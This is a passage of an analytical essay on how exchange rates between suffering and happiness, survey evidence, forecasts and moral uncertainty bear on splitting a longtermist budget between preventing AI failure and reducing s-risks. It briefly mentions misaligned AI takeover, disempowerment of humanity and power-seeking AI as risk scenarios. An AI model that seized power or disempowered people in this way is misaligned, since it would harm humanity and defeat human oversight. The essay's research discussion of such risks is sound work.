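People often respond to the kind of outcome and neglect how many individuals it affects, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In a later experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 248 participants compared 1,000 people at −100 with larger but less unhappy populations. On average, they were indifferent between the 1,000 people and a billion people at −50, whose total suffering is 500,000 times as great. Another 213 participants compared happy populations and preferred 1,000 people at +100 to a billion at +50. A lexical threshold between −50 and −100 could justify the first group's answer but wouldn't explain the second's, so both groups were probably paying more attention to averages than to totals. In another experiment, only 26% of the participants asked about unhappy populations could calculate the total for 4,000 people at −60.

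AI risk models involve very large populations, so insensitivity to scale could be especially misleading there. When 402 participants compared happy civilizations of different sizes, they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 but preferred one billion to ten billion. Another 387 participants compared unhappy civilizations, and their preference for the smaller one grew stronger as the civilizations got larger. This pattern resembles the view that happiness has an upper limit and suffering does not. However, ratings fell almost as much for larger neutral populations as for larger happy ones, so much of the effect may be a dislike of enormous populations.

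Reflection reduces some of these effects. Caviola and colleagues told some participants to follow their first gut reaction and others to think long and hard, and the second group gave more weight to totals. But participants also tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the 1,000 people at −100, apparently because the extra people raised the average. Prompts to reflect weakened this preference only slightly, even though participants said that adding unhappy people was bad when asked about the principle in the abstract. The researchers didn't use these prompts with the questions about ratios, so we don't know whether careful thought would change the rates of 1.5 and 3.

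Earlier numbers can also pull later answers toward them, an effect called anchoring. In the survey of extreme experiences, respondents gave scores before ratios, so someone who had just entered 10 and 8 might have felt obliged to answer 1.25. Most people gave larger ratios than dividing their scores would produce, so anchoring may have made the reported differences too small. Althaus's question could have a similar problem, because it mentions 100 sufferers before asking for a number.

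Lack of experience is harder to correct. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* points out that a person might make one judgment at home in front of a computer and a different one under torture. In an online exchange about s-risks, one person thought they would spend a year in the worst hell imaginable if they also got a year in the best heaven. Another would have refused the trade even for 1,000 years of heaven, and suspected that the first person had never suffered badly enough to understand it.

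People in extreme states may not be reliable judges either. Gómez-Emilsson quotes a Dostoevsky character, epileptic like Dostoevsky himself, who says one would gladly give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss before a seizure. Someone in agony might give up just as much to make it stop. Few people have felt both extremes, and nobody can compare them while feeling both at full strength.

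Choosing for oneself also differs from choosing for others. In the first Caviola experiment, participants gave the same average rate for happy and unhappy people as for happy and unhappy times within a life. But their willingness to relive their worst day in order to relive their best explained only about 1% of the variation in their answers. A rate someone accepts for their own life may also be too low for the futures Knutsson worries about, in which some people suffer and others get the happiness.

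### Should surveys determine moral weights?

An essay on the website Socrethics uses the Caviola experiments to address how much weight suffering should receive. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper doubted that moral philosophers should use the results this way. The participants' views seem inconsistent, and some, such as the preference for adding miserable people to raise an average, are hard to believe. The commenter also argued that even if the public held one coherent view, philosophers might reasonably discount the opinions of people who had never studied the subject.

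Another commenter replied that philosophers' disagreements about population ethics come down to conflicting intuitions, so other people's intuitions are relevant too. The first commenter agreed that these disagreements end in intuitions but did not think this was a reason to move toward the public's view. One of the paper's authors said that the project was mainly descriptive and that people often revise their reactions after more careful reasoning. The paper recommends caution and suggests using psychology to find out which intuitions come from unreliable processes.

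The reply works better for general principles than for numbers. If a theory's main support is that it seems obvious, evidence that few people find it obvious weakens the theory. For example, the finding that people value adding happy lives somewhat weakens the view that adding them is neutral. But an average answer of 3 is weak evidence that the right rate is 3, because the answer was 100 when the question was about pushing a button.

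Althaus accepts that many respondents will make up their numbers, but he thinks that doing so systematically and then using the numbers is often better than guessing at the whole decision. This argument is most convincing for people with extreme answers. For example, someone might say that no amount of happiness is enough in twenty of thirty dilemmas and give an average rate of a billion in the rest. That person has reason to put reducing s-risks first even if different wording would change the finite answers by a factor of 1,000. Someone whose answers vary between 3 and 100 learns mainly that they don't have a settled rate.

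Surveys could also help people with different values share a budget. Althaus suggests that the median rate among effective altruists could inform how the movement divides its resources, or serve as a starting point for compromise. The median could serve this purpose even if it isn't morally correct, but the survey has to cover the people who are party to the compromise. The Caviola experiments recruited only Americans, and most people with a stake in how AI turns out live elsewhere.

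## How much do the conclusions depend on the chosen rate?

In the surveys, asking people to push a button instead of judging a finished world raised the typical exchange rate from about 3 to 100. One person in an online discussion would accept a second of extreme suffering for ten years of extreme bliss, a rate of about 300 million, but said the figure was highly unstable across scenarios. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus expects many people's rates to fluctuate over years or even weeks. A funder can still use such an unstable rate if large changes in it don't change the recommendation.

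### Varying the rate and the forecast together

The forecasts are at least as uncertain as the rates. In the allocation model, the split depends only on *wF*/*G*, so overestimating the suffering in a failed future tenfold has the same effect as using a rate ten times too high. The table shows the share of the budget that goes to softening in the steady-returns example. Each column uses a different forecast of *G*/*F*₀, the happiness in a successful future per unit of suffering in an unsoftened failure.

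| Exchange rate | *G*/*F*₀ = 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | **55%** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | **55%** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | **55%** | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | **55%** | 0% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | **55%** |

The recommendation changes only near the bold diagonal. At a rate of 1, the recommendation is to fund prevention alone on every forecast shown, so the argument about how much suffering a failure would contain doesn't affect the decision. At a rate of 100, the three forecasts from 10 to 1,000 lead to three different splits, so the choice of forecast matters. In general, a tenfold error in either the rate or the forecast changes the recommendation only if the weighted suffering, *wF*₀, lies between about one-thirtieth of *G* and 25 times *G*.

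If returns diminish, the budget split changes more gradually across the diagonal. Softening's share would rise from 0% to 15%, 42% and then 49% with each one-cell step from the top right of the table toward the bottom left, and a tenfold error would never shift more than about a third of the budget.

The next table shows how much a wrong split raises the expected loss above the lowest loss the funder could have achieved, again assuming steady returns.

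| Softening's share | If *wF*₀ is a tenth of *G* | If *wF*₀ equals *G* | If *wF*₀ is ten times *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 14% | 184% |
| 55% | 24% | 0% | 47% |
| 100% | 52% | 7% | 0% |

A tenfold error in the rate does little damage if the true rate is in the middle column, but a hundredfold error does a lot, especially if the funder ignored softening when the suffering was large. A funder who can't rule out any of the three columns might choose the middle row, which is never the worst option.

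### Estimates of the expected ratio

Published forecasts usually come as an expected ratio, which covers the whole future, whereas *G*/*F* compares one success with one failure. If successes contain only happiness and failures only suffering,

expected ratio = [(1 − p)/p] × G/F

The two are equal when the probability of failure, *p*, is 50%. At 10%, the expected ratio is nine times *G*/*F*.

The highest published figure is 1,000,000 to 1. Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, report that they heard it privately from notable effective altruists and consider it far too high. It is based on the assumption that extreme happiness is about as good as extreme suffering is bad. If the figure were right and *p* were 10%, *G*/*F* would be about 111,000. In the steady-returns example, nobody with an exchange rate below about 37,000 should then fund softening.

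Althaus and Gloor's main objection is that such a ratio requires near certainty about the future. Suppose a forecaster's best model predicts a million units of happiness and one of suffering, but the forecaster sees a 1% chance of a million units of each. Expected suffering is then about 10,000 units, and the ratio drops from a million to 100. Even a one-in-a-million chance of the worse future would cut the ratio in half. They think a prediction as extreme as the original would need an enormous amount of evidence, and that history doesn't provide it, because technology has so far increased the suffering that people inflict on farmed animals.

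They also suspect that optimists are biased. People tend to overestimate the likelihood of good events, and working toward utopia is more inspiring than thinking about dystopia every day. Preventing extinction also appeals to people's wish to survive and protect their families, whereas the victims of a future catastrophe may be strange, small minds that evoke little sympathy. These biases could lead optimists to a wrong conclusion, but they don't show that the conclusion is wrong, and people who have made reducing suffering their career may be biased too.

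Althaus and Gloor still expect more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a bit more. But they think most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain vast amounts of it, so the median future is less likely to be good. They concede that an indifferent AI might accidentally create happy minds as well as suffering ones. But they argue that people value few arrangements of matter highly and consider many more very bad, so accidents will tend to produce very bad ones.

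In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor guesses that a future with near-maximal happiness, and perhaps some suffering, is about 40 times less likely than the wide range of futures in which civilization spreads into space and ends up with much less happiness. One reason for pessimism is that, on many views, utopia is fragile, while there are many possible kinds of dystopia. But Gloor thinks futures with astronomical suffering and almost no happiness are very rare, since most bad futures would contain "some islands of happiness".

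The expected ratio of happiness to suffering can be high even if the odds against a near-ideal future are 40 to 1. Suppose that one of 41 equally likely futures is near-ideal and contains 1,000 units of happiness, while each of the other 40 contains one unit of happiness and one of suffering. The total is 1,040 units of happiness to 40 of suffering, or 26 to 1, even though nearly 98% of these futures are no better than nothing for someone with a rate of 1. If the near-ideal future contained a million units of happiness, the ratio would be about 25,000 to 1. The expected ratio therefore depends heavily on how good the rare best case could be.

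Recent estimates mostly measure how far the future will fall short of the best feasible one. A chart in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* illustrates this with a 20% risk of losing nearly everything and surviving futures that average 10% of the best feasible future's value. On these figures, making every surviving future ideal would add 36 times as much value as eliminating the risk.

These figures can't replace an expected ratio. A future worth 10% of the best one might contain 10 units of happiness and no suffering, or 55 units of happiness and 45 of suffering. The two are equally good at an exchange rate of 1, but at a rate of 2 the first is still worth 10 and the second is worth −35.

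Estimated probabilities of failure have also changed less than their spread suggests, because forecasters are answering different questions. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, an essay from August 2025, cites estimates of human extinction this century of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In February 2026, 59 attendees of an event in the field gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The allocation model should use the broader category, because a takeover that leaves people alive is still a failure.

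Other forecasts imply that the future is worth less, or that less of its value is at stake. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* argues that the expected value of human survival and expansion into space is less positive than many people believed, so some resources should move from ensuring the population survives to improving its quality of life. Less of *G* is also at stake if aliens would make good use of the universe without us. In the optimistic scenario of *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming*, aliens would recover about a quarter of *G*, on average, after an AI failure. If nothing else changed, the exchange rate at which softening first gets money would fall from 333 to 250, a small shift compared with the disagreement about the ratio itself.

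### How likely are s-risks from AI?

Numerical estimates of the probability of s-risks are rarer than estimates for extinction. Christiano guessed that s-risks are about 100 times less likely than extinction. More recently, someone asked for a figure on LessWrong. One person replied that there is no consensus and that many people think s-risks are very unlikely compared with either extinction or success. That person thought s-risks had become more plausible, mainly because a sadistic human might control an obedient AI, but gave no probability.

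The figures would be hard to compare anyway. For Sotala and Gloor, a huge and mostly happy civilization can contain an s-risk if a small fraction of its members suffer. Christiano meant futures optimized for suffering, which he thought were the only ones that should matter even to a negative utilitarian. A person could assign a high probability to the first kind of future and a tiny probability to the second.

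Althaus and Gloor argue that people underestimate the total probability of astronomical suffering because many separate routes lead to it, each of which seems unlikely. Twenty independent routes with a 1% chance each would give an 18% chance that at least one occurs. But the routes are probably not independent. If most of them require software that can suffer, and there is only a 5% chance that software can, those routes together can't add more than 5% to the total.

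The model requires the average suffering across all failures, so the probability must be multiplied by the severity. Suppose the worst failures contain as much suffering as a success contains happiness, and other failures contain none.

| Share of failures that are this bad | *G*/*F*₀ | Exchange rate at which softening first gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 33 |
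| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,333 |

The middle row matches Christiano's guess if nearly all other failures are quiet extinctions. He also guessed that the available work on s-risks was ten times less effective, and a difference that large would rule out softening in this example, whatever the exchange rate.

### Why averaging an uncertain rate goes wrong

A person who doesn't know which exchange rate is right might use an average. If they think the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000,000 units of happiness per unit of suffering, the average is about 500,000.

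It would be just as reasonable to ask instead how much suffering one unit of happiness makes up for. The answer is either one unit or a millionth of a unit, and the average is about half a unit. At that average, it takes about two units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering, so the rate is about 2.

Changing the rate reverses the ranking of the two projects from the first example, even though the person's beliefs stay the same. Prevention added 50 units of happiness and removed 1 unit of suffering, and softening removed 5 units of suffering. At a rate of 500,000, prevention is worth 500,050 and softening is worth 2,500,000. At a rate of 2, prevention is worth 52 and softening is worth 10.

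The first average assumes that a unit of happiness matters equally on both views, so far more is at stake on the high-rate view, and that view dominates. The second assumes that a unit of suffering matters equally on both, so happiness matters a million times less on the high-rate view, and the low-rate view dominates. Even a small credence can have a large effect. With a 1% credence in a rate of 1,000,000 and 99% in a rate of 1, the first method gives a rate of about 10,000, and the second gives 1.01.

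Philosophers compare this to the two-envelopes paradox, in which one of two envelopes holds twice as much money as the other and a faulty calculation makes it seem worth swapping whichever one you hold. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, by Brian Tomasik, describes a moral version. Someone unsure whether small brains count as much as large ones can argue that small animals should take priority, because they are so numerous and might count fully. The same person can also argue that large-brained animals should take priority, because more is at stake if large brains matter far more. Tomasik thinks the moral version, unlike the ordinary one, can't be solved, because no fact determines how to compare the units of two moral theories.

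Factual uncertainty is easier to handle. Suppose two equally likely forecasts put *G*/*F* at 1 and at 1,000,000. If both predict a million units of happiness but one predicts a million units of suffering and the other predicts one, expected happiness is 1,000,000 and expected suffering is about 500,000, a ratio of about 2. If both predict one unit of suffering and disagree about the happiness, the ratio is about 500,000. The forecaster should average the amounts first and then divide. Christiano made a similar point about the claim that s-risks are a million times worse than extinction, arguing that the ratio of the expected values matters and not the expected value of the ratio.

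Some moral uncertainty has the same structure. Someone who is sure how bad suffering is, but unsure whether creating happy lives matters much, would naturally use suffering as the unit and get an average of 2. Someone who is sure how good happiness is, but unsure whether suffering deserves extra weight, would naturally use happiness as the unit and get 500,000. Many people are unsure in both ways, or can't tell which way they are unsure.

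Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, examines the two envelopes problem for comparisons between animal species. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, Michael St. Jules proposes fixing the unit by the experiences we know directly and treating how much other animals feel as ordinary uncertainty relative to those. This gives a person a starting point for comparing themselves with a chicken. It helps less with an exchange rate between suffering and happiness, because people know both directly and their experience doesn't determine which to hold fixed.

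Another option is the geometric mean, which gives the same exchange rate whether one averages the rates or their inverses. The geometric mean of 1 and 1,000,000 is 1,000. With *G*/*F*₀ = 1,000, that rate would put 55% of the budget into softening, while a rate of 2 would put none of it there and a rate of 500,000 would put all of it there. But this consistency is only a weak reason to think the geometric mean is right, and the mean is not finite for anyone with any credence in a lexical view.

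A funder can also avoid averaging. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a "moral parliament", in which each view gets votes according to how likely the person thinks it is, and expects that reducing suffering would get many votes. If the budget were split in proportion to the votes, the person in the example would put half into prevention and half into softening. This needs no common unit, but it ignores the possibility that one view has more at stake.

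### Which differences should moral views agree on?

Moorhouse and MacAskill encounter the same problem in *No Easy Eutopia*, but with moral theories instead of exchange rates. They consider a person who divides their credence equally among three views: that value has no limits, that it has both an upper and a lower limit, and that it has only an upper limit.

| Future | No limits | Both limits | Upper limit only |
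|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Numbers within a column can be compared with each other, but the columns don't share a scale. Multiplying a column by ten doesn't change the ranking of options on that view, but it gives the view ten times the influence on an average. Normalization means choosing a scale for each column, usually by picking two outcomes and assuming that the difference between them matters equally on every view. The table above uses extinction and the best feasible future, a choice Moorhouse and MacAskill call arbitrary.

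They test the methods on two options. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table below applies four methods to their illustrative values, treating a near-best future as the best feasible one and dystopia as the worst. Scores are comparable only within a row.

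| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Badness of worst future ÷ goodness of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | 3,334 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.5 |
| Worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 | 2 |

The last column works like an exchange rate between the two extremes. The same three views with the same credences produce a rate of more than 3,000 under one method and about 2 under the others. At the higher rate, the 10% chance of dystopia makes the upside-focused option far worse than extinction, while at the lower rate that option ranks best.

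The pairwise method compares two views at a time, using an outcome to which both should assign the same value. The view without limits and the view with only an upper limit both count each additional bad in full, so they should assign the same value to the worst future. The two views with an upper limit should assign the same value to the best future. Together, these comparisons make a near-best future worth 10,000 times as much on the unlimited view as on either of the others, so the unlimited view dominates the result.

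Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three methods because they make moral weights depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe people could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under these methods, people who learned this should have cut the influence of the unlimited view on familiar choices by a factor of a billion, which seems absurd.

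They find variance normalization more plausible. It assumes that every view has the same amount at stake across a typical spread of outcomes, measured by the standard deviation. In their calculation, this puts the safety-focused option only slightly ahead of the other. They find the pairwise approach plausible too, so the two methods they take most seriously rank the options differently. They draw no strong conclusions from this, but suggest that unlimited views should have more influence when every option is better than extinction.

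### Do values or forecasts drive priorities?

In an online question-and-answer session, Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, thought that people who focus on s-risks differ from other longtermists (people who give priority to improving the very long-run future) in both their morals and their forecasts. He guessed that moral disagreement mattered more, since people agree more about the facts. He said that someone with his factual beliefs and MacAskill's values would probably not make s-risks the top priority. Another respondent said that most suffering-focused effective altruists they knew accepted that a small chance of a vast, flourishing future dominates the expected value of the future on many moral views.

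Baumann's test should swap forecasts as well as values. Suppose a pessimist has an exchange rate of 1,000 and puts *G*/*F*₀ at 100, while an optimist has a rate of 1 and puts it at 10,000. In the steady-returns example, the pessimist funds only softening and the optimist only prevention. Giving the pessimist the optimist's values would move all the money to prevention, as Baumann expects, but so would giving the pessimist the optimist's forecast. The optimist would switch to softening only after adopting both the pessimist's values and the pessimist's forecast. Swapping values therefore shows that a change in values is enough to change the pessimist's priorities, but it doesn't rule out that a change in forecast would also be enough.

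The distinction affects how people should respond to disagreement. Althaus suggests that someone with an unusually high or low expected ratio should worry that they are biased or have ignored other people's judgment. It is less clear that rationality requires anyone to move their exchange rate toward the average.

A public debate in March 2025 gives some evidence about people's actual reasons. During *Existential Choices Debate Week*, users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether it was better, on the margin, to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of futures in which "we" survive. Some participants in the *Discussion Thread* gave moral reasons. One was a negative utilitarian who saw nothing bad in extinction itself, and another saw no value in adding happy people. Others expected the future to contain more bad than good, or thought that improving it was more important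 but much harder than preventing extinction. This last reason, tractability, came up repeatedly, and it is a factual question about what the work can achieve.

Definitions caused some of the disagreement. The debate counted any intelligent life from Earth as "we", so an AI takeover that killed everyone might not count as extinction. One participant ignored this definition when voting. In Tremlett's (2025) written discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1% this century. MacAskill gave a 1–5% chance of passing a point after which it would be inevitable. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the chance that a misaligned AI wipes out the biosphere at about 90% without a global moratorium, and doubted that the AI would count morally. These differences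 are enough to explain why they would set different priorities, even if they all used the same exchange rate.

They also disagreed about which effects last. Mogensen argued that extinction is permanent, whereas improvements to values and institutions may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, for example through institutions enforced by AI. He also expected far more money to go toward preventing extinction. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, and he calculated that this implies Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Tremlett replied that officials designed the figure for much smaller trade-offs.

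In *jackva's quick takes*, forum user jackva argues that settling the question would have little practical value because few projects predictably help with only one side of it, and that debating it in public could alienate potential allies. The objection is weaker for backup goals and other kinds of pure softening, but much of the work that participants discussed, such as AI governance, serves both aims.

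Priorities have shifted since then, apparently without a change in anyone's exchange rate. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a move toward risks such as extreme concentration of power. The people Hutchinson spoke to gave mainly factual reasons. They said alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago, since current models understand human requests fairly well. In their view, AI is also advancing gradually enough for some people to plan how to seize control of it, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt, and American politics is in worse condition than many had expected by now.

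MacAskill replied that AI safety was never mainly about extinction in the relevant sense. He thinks humanity would survive most AI takeovers, and that the AI would spread into space in essentially all of them. He put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading into space below 1%, and the chance of one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilization above 50%. Riché assumed that a misaligned AI would spread only half the time, so using MacAskill's view could double the estimate of expected suffering in a failure.

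MacAskill also reported a survey of 16 people at a meeting in February 2026. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risks fifth out of nine. The sample was tiny and possibly unrepresentative, but the ranking fits the shift Hutchinson describes.

Hutchinson now gives somewhat more priority to risks other than extinction, but is unsure how far to go and worries that the change is partly deference to a general mood, the reasons for which are not fully clear. Events at AI companies have made the threat of people grabbing power more vivid, and more people will join a coalition against concentrated power than one against extinction. Either could change what longtermists work on without being a good reason to change it.
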